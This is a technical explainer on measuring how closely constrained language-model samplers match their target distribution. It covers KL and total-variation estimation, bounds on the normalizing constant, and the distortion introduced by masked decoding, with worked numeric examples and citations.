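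We can estimate V* at a prefix by continuing it many times and counting how often the word appears. The same paper finds that Google's Gemma-2B writes "amazing" in about 0.23% of 30-token texts. If a prefix has that value, 10,000 continuations will produce about 23 hits, for a relative error of 21%. We can run that many continuations for a few prefixes, but not for all of them.

For common openings, we can estimate V* relative to Z by comparing the exact samples with the base model's draws. Cutting an exact sample after t tokens gives an exact sample of the target's t-token prefixes, and Zhao and colleagues use these prefixes for training. The target probability of a prefix is p(prefix)V*(prefix)/Z, so if an opening starts 3% of the exact samples but only 1% of the base model's draws, its V* is about three times Z.

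### Simulating a text and its continuation together

Some targets allow exact sampling without rejection. In infilling, the sampler receives a continuation o and has to write the passage y that comes before it. The tilt is p(o | y), the probability that the base model would continue y with o, and Z is p(o). If o has ten tokens with a probability of about 0.2 each, Z is about 10⁻⁷, so the model would take around ten million draws to produce o.

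Instead, we can let the model write the passage and then the continuation, and use whatever continuation comes out. The probability of the pair can be factored in two ways:

p(y) × p(o | y) = p(o) × p(y | o)

The way we drew the pair gives the same distribution as drawing the continuation o first and then drawing the passage y from the infilling target for o. So y is an exact sample from the infilling target given o, and getting it takes one draw.

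Zhao and colleagues took this trick from earlier work on bidirectional Monte Carlo and used it with a small model trained on simple stories. The model wrote 25 tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". The first 15 served as the passage and the last 10 as the continuation. The team trained samplers on such pairs and measured each sampler's KL divergence in both directions, averaged over 2,000 continuations.

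However, the designer can't choose the continuation, and each one comes with only one exact passage. This is enough to average a sampler's error over typical continuations, but not to study one continuation in detail. Getting a particular continuation means drawing until it appears, which is rejection sampling again. A fixed requirement, such as containing "amazing", also needs rejection sampling.

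The trick also leaves Z unknown for each continuation, but exact samples help to bracket it. Take a sampler q whose probabilities we can compute, and give each text the weight w(y) = p(y)τ(y)/q(y). Since w(y) equals Z × p*(y)/q(y),

average of log w over draws from q = log Z − KL(q || p*)

average of log w over exact samples = log Z + KL(p* || q)

The first average is at or below log Z, the second is at or above it, and the gap between them is the sum of the two divergences. In the five-outcome case with the soft target, using the base model as q gives averages of 1.00 and 1.76, while the true log Z is 1.43. Zhao and colleagues narrow this gap by averaging the weights of many draws, or of many SMC particles, before taking the logarithm. Their upper bound needs only one exact sample for each run.

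### Three grades of exactness

How much a designer knows about the target determines which comparisons are possible.

| What the designer has | How to get it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The whole normalized distribution | Listing, or recursion with a finite-state base model | Any distance measure with no sampling error in the target; V* and next-token probabilities at every prefix |
| Normalized probabilities with an estimated Z | Rejection sampling from a pretrained model | Estimates of forward KL, reverse KL and total variation; V* at a few chosen prefixes |
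| Exact samples only | Rejection sampling from a model that returns text without probabilities | Comparison of statistics such as length, diversity or the position of the required word; ranking samplers by forward KL |

Joint simulation falls between the last two rows: it gives exact samples and unnormalized probabilities, but only bounds on Z.

An error in the estimate of Z doesn't change how samplers rank by forward or reverse KL, because it shifts all the samplers equally. For example, an estimate that is 4.5% too high makes log Z about 0.045 too high, which lowers every forward KL by 0.045 nats and raises every reverse KL by the same amount. But with only two valid texts, the confidence interval for Z spans 3.4 nats, so the absolute distances mean little.

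A good estimate of Z is especially useful for samplers that always produce valid text. For any such sampler q, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* proves that

KL(q || p) = KL(q || p*) + log(1/Z)

The last term is the smallest distance from the base model that a sampler can have while always meeting the constraint, and the filtered model is exactly that far away. For "amazing" under Gemma-2B, this minimum is about 6.1 nats. If an always-valid sampler is 8 nats from the base model, about 1.9 nats are distortion that the constraint did not require.

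If we can compute the probability q(y) that a sampler assigns to any output y, exact samples are enough to compute its cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y) over those samples. Unlike in the motif tasks, we don't know the target's entropy, so we can't subtract it to get the forward KL. But the target's entropy is the same for every sampler, so cross-entropy ranks samplers in the same order as forward KL.

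### Settings that change the target

Rejection sampling is exact for the model the draws actually come from, which may differ from the model the designer intended. The most common cause of this mismatch is truncated sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, it keeps the first three and raises their probabilities to about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The fourth can never appear, even if it is the word the task requires.

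The effect grows with length. If truncation removed a tenth of the probability at every step, over 30 tokens it would rule out 96% of the base model's output and make each remaining text about 24 times as likely. A decoding temperature below 1 also shifts probability toward likely tokens, though it rules nothing out. Neither change is visible in the samples, which all contain the required word and may even read better.

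Khalifa and colleagues measured diversity on texts drawn with top-p at 0.9, but estimated KL from separate texts drawn without truncation. They also used top-p when they measured the share of biographies about women in a large sample, so the right weight for the untruncated model may not be 12.5. The safest settings are a temperature of 1 and no truncation. A designer who wants truncated text can treat the truncated model as the base model, but must then compute every p(y) from the rescaled probabilities.

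Length limits also change Z, because a longer text has more chances to include the word. If "amazing" is equally likely at every position, the 0.23% that Gemma-2B reaches in 30 tokens would become about 2.3% in 300. Published figures can disagree even for the same word and model. Khalifa and colleagues list "amazing" at a frequency of 0.001 under GPT-2, but in another experiment they found it in 4,600 of a million texts, 4.6 times as often. They don't explain the difference, which could come from a change in length or sampling settings. Z should therefore be determined under the same settings as the test. The designer also has to decide whether a text cut off at the limit counts as an output. If it does, its probability omits the end-token factor that a finished text's probability includes.

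Tokenization causes a subtler problem, because a language model assigns probabilities to token sequences and several sequences can spell the same string. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski et al., 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, which can spell "cab" in four ways. The probability of the string is the sum over all four, but people usually score only the tokenizer's default split. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that string probabilities computed this way can add up to less than 1. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the full sum is #P-hard in general.

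A text's default split into tokens usually carries nearly all of its probability. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the probability summed over all splits for GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, and found that log-likelihood usually improved by less than 0.5%. The gain reached about 2% on transcribed speech, and long, rare words tended to increase it. But KL depends on absolute differences in log-probability rather than percentages. On Wikipedia text, the gap for GPT-2 was 0.005 bits per character, or about 0.45 nats over 130 characters. That is ten times the error from estimating Z with 500 valid texts. Some of the gap cancels if the sampler and the base model favor the same splits, but a designer can't assume that all of it does.

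It is simpler to avoid the problem by treating the token sequence, not the string, as the outcome. The designer saves the token IDs as drawn and scores them without retokenizing the text, which makes p(y) exact. The constraint check should still run on the decoded text, since a search for one token ID would miss "amazing" whenever the model produces it as several tokens. This approach requires the sampler and the base model to share a tokenizer. If they don't, the comparison has to use strings, and the sums over tokenizations have to be estimated.

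## Scoring a sampler against the target

How to score a sampler depends on whether we can compute q(y), the probability that it produces a particular text y. We can for a fine-tuned model, by multiplying its next-token probabilities. We can also do this for masked decoding and value-guided decoding, because they compute the next-token distribution they sample from at each step. We usually can't for SMC. Zhao and colleagues note that an SMC output depends on the whole set of particles, so q(y) is a sum over every set that could have led to y. Markov chain and backtracking samplers have a similar problem, since many histories of edits can end in the same text. When we can't compute q(y), we have to score the sampler from its outputs alone.

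### When we can compute the sampler's probabilities

We estimate forward KL from m exact samples and reverse KL from n of the sampler's own outputs:

forward KL ≈ (1/m) Σ [log p(y) + log τ(y) − log q(y)] − log Z, summed over the exact samples

reverse KL ≈ (1/n) Σ [log q(y) − log p(y) − log τ(y)] + log Z, summed over the sampler's outputs

The standard error of each average is the standard deviation of the bracketed terms divided by the square root of their number. If the standard deviation is about 5 nats, 250 exact samples give an estimate of the forward KL with a standard error of about 0.3 nats.

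Scoring needs exact samples from the target that were not used to build the sampler, because a model that has memorized them will look closer to the target than it is. Xun and colleagues hold out 250 for each task.

Exact samples also let us estimate the total variation between p* and q, which is the total amount by which p* exceeds q. The estimate is the average of max(0, 1 − q(y)/p*(y)) over the exact samples. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a few extreme texts can't dominate it.

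The two KL directions can rank samplers differently. Zhao and colleagues trained six samplers to write toxic stories. Proximal policy optimization (PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) had the lowest reverse KL, at 0.98 nats, but the third-lowest forward KL, at 1.32 nats. Their own method, which learns an estimate of the value function, had the lowest forward KL, at 1.07 nats.

### Why the sampler's own outputs are not enough

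Exact samples take a lot of compute to draw, but forward KL can also be estimated from the sampler's outputs by importance sampling, with weights w(y) = p(y)τ(y)/q(y). The average weight estimates Z. To estimate forward KL, average log w, weighting each output by w, and subtract the log of the Z estimate. Khalifa and colleagues tracked their training this way, using outputs from an earlier version of the model. The estimate is accurate given enough draws, but the number needed can be very large.

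Suppose the target splits its probability equally between two groups of texts, A and B. A sampler reproduces the proportions within each group perfectly but produces a text from A only once in a million draws. Its true forward KL is about 6.2 nats. In 10,000 draws we will almost certainly see only texts from B, which all have the same weight, Z/2. The estimate of Z is then half the true value, and the estimate of forward KL is exactly zero.

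Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling needs about exp(KL(p* || q)) draws when the log-ratios of target to sampler probability cluster around their mean. That is about 22,000 draws for a forward KL of 10 nats and 485 million for 20. With far fewer draws, the estimate of Z will probably be too low. The two-group sampler needs roughly a million draws, rather than the exp(6.2) ≈ 500 this rule gives, because its log-ratios don't cluster (half are about −0.7 and half about 13).

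Taking more draws also reduces the error slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, derives an error bound that shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of draws. The spread of the weights is not a reliable warning either. Chatterjee and Diaconis call the variance estimated from the draws inherently unreliable as a test of convergence, and in the two-group example that estimate is zero.

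Comparing the sampler's average weight with an independent value of Z does reveal the problem. If Z is twice the average weight, the outputs have missed regions that hold half of the target's probability. Reverse KL needs the independent value too. The two-group sampler's reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, with the true Z, but it also comes out as zero when Z is estimated from the sampler's own weights.

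### Scoring validity and fidelity apart

Under a yes-or-no constraint, a sampler can go wrong by producing invalid text or by producing valid text in the wrong proportions. Write S for the set of valid texts, q(S) for the hit rate, and q_S for the distribution of the sampler's valid outputs, so that q_S(y) = q(y)/q(S). Substituting this into the definition of forward KL gives

KL(p* || q) = KL(p* || q_S) + log(1/q(S))

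The last term is the penalty for invalid text, and the term before it measures fidelity. Reverse KL doesn't split this way, so we compute it for q_S alone. The table gives these quantities for the four samplers from the five-outcome case, with the filtered model as the target.

| Sampler | Hit rate | log(1/hit rate) | Forward KL, valid outputs | Reverse KL, valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
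| Outcome 2 only | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0.82 |
| Leaky | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lopsided | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Nearly all of the leaky sampler's divergence comes from invalid outputs, which a validity check can remove. The check does little for the lopsided sampler, because nearly all of that sampler's divergence is in its valid outputs. The base model has perfect fidelity because discarding its invalid outputs is rejection sampling.

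Scoring on fidelity alone would therefore always favor the base model, so the score must also include the compute needed to produce a valid output. On average, this is the compute for one output divided by the hit rate. Xun and colleagues require a hit rate of at least 10% and allow at most two model inferences per generated response, then compare the fidelity of the samplers that meet both limits.

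The hit rate is estimated from 1,024 outputs, so at a true rate of 10% the estimate has a relative error of about 9%. This error shifts forward and reverse KL by about 0.09 nats each, in opposite directions.

A test by Khalifa and colleagues shows the problem with choosing a model by loss or hit rate alone. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,100 exact samples containing "amazing" and measured the loss on 500 others, which ranks versions of the model by forward KL. The version with the lowest loss produced the word in only 56% of its outputs, which adds 0.58 nats to its forward KL. Versions with higher hit rates tended to have higher losses because they had overfitted, so choosing by hit rate would have selected an overfitted model.

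With a graded tilt that is positive everywhere, no text is invalid, and the two KL divergences apply to the sampler's whole output.

### Infinite forward KL and caps

Forward KL is infinite if the sampler gives zero probability to any text that has positive probability under the target. Masked decoding avoids this when its mask is correct, but top-p sampling often doesn't, and neither does a sampler that returns stored texts. Xun and colleagues include a baseline of this last kind, called Replay, which picks at random from a set of exact samples from the target. None of the 250 held-out samples is in any of Replay's sets, so each contributes an infinite log-ratio.

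Each exact sample's log-ratio is capped at C = 50 nats before averaging, so that one missed text doesn't dominate the score. A text reaches the cap when the sampler's probability for it is at most about 2 × 10⁻²² times the target's.

The cap C determines how much a missing region adds to the score, so it can change how samplers rank. Suppose sampler 1 never produces 2% of the target's text and reproduces the rest in perfect proportion. Sampler 2 covers everything but has a forward KL of 0.5 nats, with no log-ratio above 10, so it scores 0.5 at any cap of 10 or more. Sampler 1's score rises from 0.18 at C = 10 to 0.98 at C = 50, and it ranks below sampler 2 once the cap exceeds about 26.

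The choice of cap depends on how much a missing region matters to the user, so neither cap is the correct one. It is best to report the share of exact samples that reached the cap and to repeat the ranking with other caps. Xun and colleagues tried caps from 10 to 200 and found their main comparisons held. For samplers other than Replay that passed the hit-rate threshold, fewer than 5% of the held-out samples reached the cap of 50.

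The cap mattered more for samplers that failed the threshold. These receive the score of a stand-in that always returns the same valid text, whose capped forward KL is almost exactly C. One failure among the benchmark's 21 tasks can therefore raise a method's average by up to 2.4 nats at C = 50, but by no more than 0.5 nats at C = 10.

An estimate from a finite number of samples doesn't prove that the sampler covers the whole target. If the sampler misses a region holding 1% of the target's probability, there is an 8% chance that 250 exact samples from the target will include no text from that region.

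### When only the outputs are available

If the target has few outcomes, we can draw n outputs, count how often each outcome appears, and compute the total variation distance between these frequencies and the target. Forward KL works badly here, because an outcome that hasn't appeared yet has frequency zero.

Even a perfect sampler won't score zero. In n draws, the frequency of an outcome with probability p misses p by about √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n) on average. Adding this up over K equally likely outcomes and halving the sum gives an expected total variation of about

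√(K/(2πn))

With 1,000 equally likely outcomes and 10,000 draws, this floor is about 0.13. Lowering it to 0.01 takes about 1.6 million draws. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) shows that equal probabilities are essentially the worst case for a given number of outcomes, since for large n the largest possible floor is this formula with K − 1 in place of K.

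Han and colleagues also prove that the number of draws must grow at least in proportion to the number of outcomes. With fewer draws than outcomes, the histogram is nearly useless. For example, a perfect sampler over the roughly one million binary strings of length 20 has a measured total variation of about 0.99 from the target after 10,000 draws.

The average total variation of a perfect sampler, or the floor, depends on the target, so raw scores from different targets aren't comparable. With 500 draws, the floor is about 0.06 for ten equally likely outcomes and 0.18 for a hundred. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) therefore report excess total variation, which is the measured value minus the floor. They estimate the floor by repeatedly simulating the same number of draws from the target and averaging the total variation. They exclude responses that name no valid outcome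 and report the rate of such responses separately.

Subtracting the floor makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't recover the true distance. Suppose 1,000 outcomes should be equally likely, but a sampler makes half of them 10% too common and the other half 10% too rare. Its true total variation is 0.05. At 10,000 draws, its measured value averages only 0.006 above the floor, because sampling noise hides most of the bias. At a million draws, the measured value is 0.050, the floor is 0.013 and the excess is 0.037. On average the raw value overstates the true distance, and the excess usually understates it, so both are worth reporting.

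Excess total variation can be negative for a bad sampler. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.7 and a million others share the remaining 0.3. A sampler that always returns the common outcome has a true total variation of 0.3. At 500 draws its measured value is also 0.3, while a perfect sampler averages about 0.308, because hardly any rare outcome appears twice and the split between common and rare outcomes fluctuates. The first sampler's excess is therefore −0.008. Arabi and colleagues found the same bias in a training reward based on measured total variation. For some targets, that reward favors a model that never produces the rare outcomes over one that samples perfectly.

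When the space is too large for a histogram, we can compare marginals, the distributions of features such as the first token, the length, or the position of the required word. With a finite-state base model, the recursion gives the target's marginals exactly. With a pretrained model, we estimate them from exact samples. Reducing a text to one feature can't increase the total variation or the KL divergence, so either measure computed on a marginal is a lower bound on its value for the full distributions. If a sampler starts with token A 35% of the time and the target does so 20% of the time, the total variation between them is at least 0.15.

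Matching the target on a marginal is much weaker evidence than matching the full distribution, because the sampler may be wrong on a feature nobody measured. The measured features should therefore be ones that would expose likely faults. Poor lookahead shows up in the early tokens and the position of the word, and collapse shows up in the number of distinct outputs. Choosing the features before looking at the results helps, because among twenty features one will often look wrong by chance.

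Marginals have a noise floor too. If the target marginal is estimated from m exact samples and compared with n sampler outputs, sampling error in both sets contributes to the floor, which becomes √((K/2π)(1/n + 1/m)) for K equally likely bins. With 20 bins, 500 exact samples and 10,000 outputs, the floor is about 0.08, and drawing more outputs would hardly lower it.

### Bounds on log Z

Samplers that compute weights as they run, such as SMC, allow a stronger check. SMC gives every particle a weight at each step, and the product of each step's average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. On average, the logarithm of this estimate is at most log Z.

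For the upper bound, Zhao and colleagues rerun the sampler with an exact sample as one of the particles. That particle keeps the exact sample's tokens and stays in through every round of copying and dropping, while the others proceed as usual. The upper bound is the average logarithm over these runs.

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) introduced this way of bounding log Z from above and below, and used the gap between the bounds to judge samples. The gap equals the sum of the two KL divergences between an ordinary run and a planted run, where a run includes every particle and every copying decision. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) notes that dropping variables can't increase a KL divergence. The gap is therefore an upper bound on the symmetrized divergence (forward plus reverse KL) between the target and the distribution of the single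 text that the sampler returns. This bound doesn't require computing q(y).

The five-outcome case with the soft target shows the bounds tightening. Here the true log Z is 1.43, and each particle is a complete draw from the base model, with no copying along the way.

| Particles | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 0.06 |

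With two particles, the sampler picks one of its two texts with probability proportional to weight. The symmetrized divergence between that text's distribution and the target is 0.23, below the gap of 0.38. If we know log Z from the task, we can bound each direction separately. The lower bound's shortfall from log Z is at least the reverse KL, and the upper bound's excess over log Z is at least the forward KL.

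*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) extended the idea to Markov chain samplers. Its method runs one chain from an easy starting distribution through a series of intermediate distributions to the target, and another backwards from an exact sample. *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming* (Cusumano-Towner, 2016) bounds the symmetrized divergence for a broad class of SMC samplers using a trusted reference sampler instead of exact samples. The reliability of the result then depends on the assumptions about that reference. These methods give no bound for a backtracking sampler that returns text without weights, so we have to rely on histograms and marginals.

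A small gap shows that the outputs are close to the target, but a large gap may only mean that the bounds are loose. They are usually loose because particles rarely reach text with a high target probability. For independent particles, the average weight in a planted run is at least the exact sample's weight divided by the number of particles N. The upper bound therefore exceeds log Z by at least KL(p* || q) − log N, where q is the proposal distribution. If that divergence is 20 nats, the upper bound is still at least 13 nats too high with a thousand particles, and each tenfold increase in N lowers it by at most 2.3 nats.

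Yes-or-no constraints can make the lower bound fail. If no particle meets the constraint, the estimate of Z is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Zhao and colleagues required stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Independent draws from the base model generally produced none, so the lower bound was useless. SMC with a learned value estimate eventually gave tight bounds when the base model proposed the tokens. When the value estimate also guided the choice of tokens, the bounds became tight with orders of magnitude fewer particles.

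### What to report

- Forward and reverse KL on valid outputs, with their standard errors, the number of held-out exact samples, any cap, and the share of samples that reached it. If q(y) is unavailable, give the raw and excess total variation, or the marginals, together with the number of draws.
- The hit rate and the number of outputs behind it.
- The cost of building the sampler, including draws spent on choosing settings and on rejected candidates. Xun and colleagues count generating a response, scoring one, or taking a gradient step on one as a single inference each, which they find accurate to within a factor of two.
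- The cost per output, and that cost divided by the hit rate.
- Rejection sampling as a baseline. It needs 1/Z draws per valid output but no building, so another sampler has to recover its building cost. With Z = 10⁻⁴, a sampler that takes a million inferences to build and ten per valid output becomes cheaper only after about 100 valid outputs. With Z = 10⁻², it takes about 11,000.
- Fine-tuning on exact samples as a second baseline, at the same total cost as the method under test. The budget must cover finding the samples as well as training on them. Xun and colleagues spend three quarters of it on drawing and one quarter on training.

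## How masked decoding distorts the target

Masked decoding is a common way to make a language model write valid JSON, SQL or code. A task with 17 valid strings is enough to show that this method doesn't sample from the target distribution.

In an example from Özgü and colleagues, the base model generates five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 are equally likely under the base model, so the filtered model gives each a probability of 1/17, or about 5.9%.

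Masked decoding starts with 0 half the time, because both digits can lead to a valid string. After a 0, the mask forbids every 1, so the output has to be 00000. That string therefore appears half the time, and each of the other 16 appears 1/32 of the time. The errors are:

total variation = 1/2 − 1/17 ≈ 0.44

forward KL = (1/17) ln(2/17) + (16/17) ln(32/17) ≈ 0.47 nats

reverse KL = (1/2) ln(17/2) + (1/2) ln(17/32) ≈ 0.75 nats

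Rejection sampling would avoid all of this error at a cost of fewer than two draws per valid string.

The grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which also tested it on Mixtral, an open language model. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral complied about 90% of the time. With masked decoding under this grammar, only 30% of its outputs ended in 1, because so many were 00000.

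### What the mask leaves out

Under the target, the probability that the next token is v equals the base model's probability for v times V*(prefix, v)/V*(prefix), where V* is the probability that the base model goes on to produce valid text. In the example, V* is 1/16 after a 0, 1 after a 1, and 17/32 at the start, so the first token is 0 with probability 1/2 × (1/16)/(17/32) = 1/17.

Masked decoding in effect replaces V* with 1 wherever it is above zero. A prefix that leads to valid text once in a million tries counts as much as one that always does. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking gets a step right only if V* is the same after every allowed token, and that the reverse KL of a single step is at most the log of the ratio of the largest to the smallest of these values. Here the ratio is 16, so the bound is 2.77 nats. The actual error is 0.75 nats, all of it from the first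 digit.

We can also work out which texts masking favors. At each step, the mask allows some share of the base model's probability, and masked decoding divides by that share. Let w(y) be the product of these shares over the whole text. Then masked decoding returns a valid text y with probability

q(y) = p(y)/w(y)

This w(y) is the importance weight from the previous section. The more probability the mask removes while generating a text, the more often masked decoding returns that text. The string 00000 has w = 1/16, so masked decoding raises its probability from 1/32 to 1/2. The other strings have w = 1 and stay at 1/32.

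*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library wants the rank of a matrix. The base model gives 57% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19% to its replacement `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask allows the token "matrix", since some valid names begin with it, and then forbids "rank". As a result, masked decoding returns `matrix_power` 58% of the time and the correct function 20% of the time, even though the base model gives the correct function 96 times the probability of `matrix_power`.

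The problem in left-to-right generation also affects masked diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill in some of them at each step. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) proves that even if each step samples exactly under the constraint, the steps together generally distort the model's relative probabilities.

### How large the error can get

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-token example in which the error can be arbitrarily large. The base model's first token is A with probability 1 − p_b and B with probability p_b. After A, both continuations are valid and equally likely. After B, only A is valid, and the base model generates it with a tiny probability ε.

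Masked decoding starts with B with the same probability as the base model, p_b, and must then finish with A. It therefore returns BA with probability p_b, although the target assigns almost no probability to BA. As ε approaches zero, the forward KL approaches ln(1/(1 − p_b)), which is 2.3 nats at p_b = 0.9 and 6.9 nats at p_b = 0.999.

For a given task, though, there is a limit. Since w(y) is never above 1, masked decoding returns each valid text at least as often as the base model does, and the base model's probability for it is Z times the target's. It follows that

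forward KL ≤ ln(1/Z) and total variation ≤ 1 − Z

The two-token example approaches both limits as ε shrinks. Reverse KL has no such limit, even for a fixed Z. At p_b = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, reverse KL is 3.9 nats, and each tenfold cut in ε adds about 2.1 nats.

### Learning from earlier outputs

Park and colleagues proposed a correction called ASAp, which estimates V* from its own past outputs. It begins as masked decoding, with an estimate of 1 for every allowed prefix. After each output, it works back from the last token and subtracts the probability that the mask removed. This is the backward recursion, applied only to prefixes that have already been sampled. The estimates never fall below V*, and they converge to it as outputs accumulate.

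In the 17-string example, the method learns the exact value of V* after a 0 the first time it returns 00000, and every later output follows the target. But the first output of any run is no better than one from masking. The estimates also depend on the prompt, so the method has to start over for each new prompt.

Realistic grammars have far more dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each error before it can correct for it, so with many possible errors it is about as slow as rejection sampling. Park and colleagues generated 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing, and on some problems the KL barely improved. The number of correct programs varied widely. On one problem ASAp returned 1,588 and masking returned 12, but on another, where ASAp converged slowly, it returned 69 and masking returned 363.

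The KL in these tests is a proxy because it measures distance from the base model instead of from the target. For a sampler whose outputs are always valid, the two distances differ by log(1/Z), whose value Park and colleagues didn't know, so the proxy can rank samplers on the same problem but doesn't measure how close any of them is to the target.

### Going back during generation

AdapTrack, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the same kind of estimates but updates them during generation. Whenever the mask removes probability, the method recalculates the probability of each earlier token. It keeps each token with probability equal to the new value divided by the old one, and otherwise switches to a different token and continues from there. In the PyTorch example, masking "rank" lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60% to 0.55%, so the method keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time.

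In the 17-string example, this method gives the correct probability on the first output. It starts with 0 half the time, and that 0 must then pass four checks, one each time the mask forbids a 1. The probability of returning 00000 is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17.

Li and colleagues reran the earlier tests with the same model (Mistral-7B) and the same proxy. The table gives average KL divergence from the base model. Each column includes its own unknown constant, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

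| Method | String programs | Bit-vector programs | Parsing | 17-string grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked decoding | 11.37 | 7.13 | 19.86 | 23.05 |
| ASAp | 12.05 | 7.76 | 19.85 | 19.87 |
| AdapTrack | 9.31 | 7.04 | 16.86 | 19.53 |

AdapTrack has the lowest KL in every column, though its lead on bit-vector programs is small. ASAp does worse than plain masking on both kinds of program. On the 17-string grammar, AdapTrack's KL is about 3.5 lower than masking's. With a uniform base model, no method could gain more than 0.75 nats, so Mistral-7B must have been far from uniform on this task. AdapTrack carried its estimates over from one output to the next in these tests, so the figures don't show how well it does on a single request.

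In a separate test on completing function names, AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking in one setting and 60% more often in another.

### Predicting validity from the parser

A masking tool for a grammar already runs a parser, which tracks where the text stands in the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks progress through the current word or symbol. SHIM, a method from Özgü and colleagues, predicts V* from these two states and the candidate token. It trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs, labeling every token by whether the finished text was valid. During generation, it multiplies each allowed token's probability by the predicted V*. Fitting takes at most five minutes per grammar. The prediction is approximate because the language model may continue two texts differently even when both leave the parser in the same state.

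The table averages the results over 14 bit-vector grammars, again with Mistral-7B. ASAp was limited to 100 outputs per grammar.

| Method | Forward KL (proxy) | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masked decoding | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.03 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.04 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.13 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression is faster than masking, probably because it avoids dead ends that force long completions. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output, while SHIM took three or four seconds.

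These KL figures also use a proxy. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from the base model, kept the valid ones, and rescaled both the target and the sampler to sum to 1 over that set. Valid text outside the set doesn't count, however often the sampler returns it, so the proxy can hide the kind of error that masking makes. In the two-token example with p_b = 0.9 and ε = 10⁻⁵, a thousand base-model draws would almost certainly include AA and AB but not BA. Masked decoding gives AA and AB equal probability, as the target does, so its proxy KL would be zero. Yet it returns BA 90% of the time, and its true forward KL is 2.3 nats. Scoring the sampler's actual probabilities, without rescaling, and estimating Z from the same draws would fix this.

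### Weighting the outputs

We can also keep masked decoding and correct its outputs with w(y). Ye and colleagues accept an output with probability w(y) and otherwise try again. Accepted outputs follow the target exactly, but the acceptance rate is Z, the same as for rejection sampling. Their method therefore stops after a set number of failures (at most four in their tests), generates the same number of new outputs, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. On document retrieval, this raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.640. They do not report a measurement of divergence from the target.

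Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, use the weights in SMC. Checking every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 can be very slow, so their method draws a token from the base model and checks only that one. If the token is invalid, the method removes it and draws again. The first valid token has the same distribution as under masking.

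To compute the weight, the method also needs the share of probability that the mask would have allowed, which it can't know without checking every token. So it continues drawing until it finds a second valid token, and estimates the share as

(1 − m)/(n + 1)

where m is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. After a 0 in the 17-string example, the true share is 1/2. The estimate is 1 a quarter of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1/4 the rest of the time, which averages to 1/2. SMC only needs the estimate to be right on average.

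Weighting even a few masked outputs reduces the distortion. If we generate five outputs in the 17-string example and pick one in proportion to its exact weight, 00000 comes up about 10% of the time instead of 50%.

Lipkin and colleagues compared using five particles with generating a single masked output. They measured task scores and running time, but not divergence from the target. With five particles, accuracy rose from 18% to 53% on inferring goals, from 78% to 90% on JSON, and from 57% to 61% on SQL. Scores for designing molecules and matching patterns hardly changed. Generation took 2.6 to 5 times as long.

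Only the two tasks that didn't improve have an exact check, which allows a prefix only if it can be completed. On the other three, masked decoding can reach a prefix with no valid completion and return invalid text. Part of the gain on those three tasks probably comes from avoiding invalid outputs, rather than from sampling valid ones in the right proportions.

### When masking is good enough

The case for masking is that it takes little compute and that the distortion is often too small to matter. The distortion is small when the base model is already likely to choose a valid token at every step, because w(y) is then close to 1 for nearly every text, and so is Z. If 99% of the base model's outputs are valid, the total variation distance between the masked distribution and the target is at most 0.01.

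In the JSON test by Lipkin and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid document 68% of the time without a mask. That only guarantees that the total variation distance between the masked decoder's distribution and the target is at most 0.32 on average.

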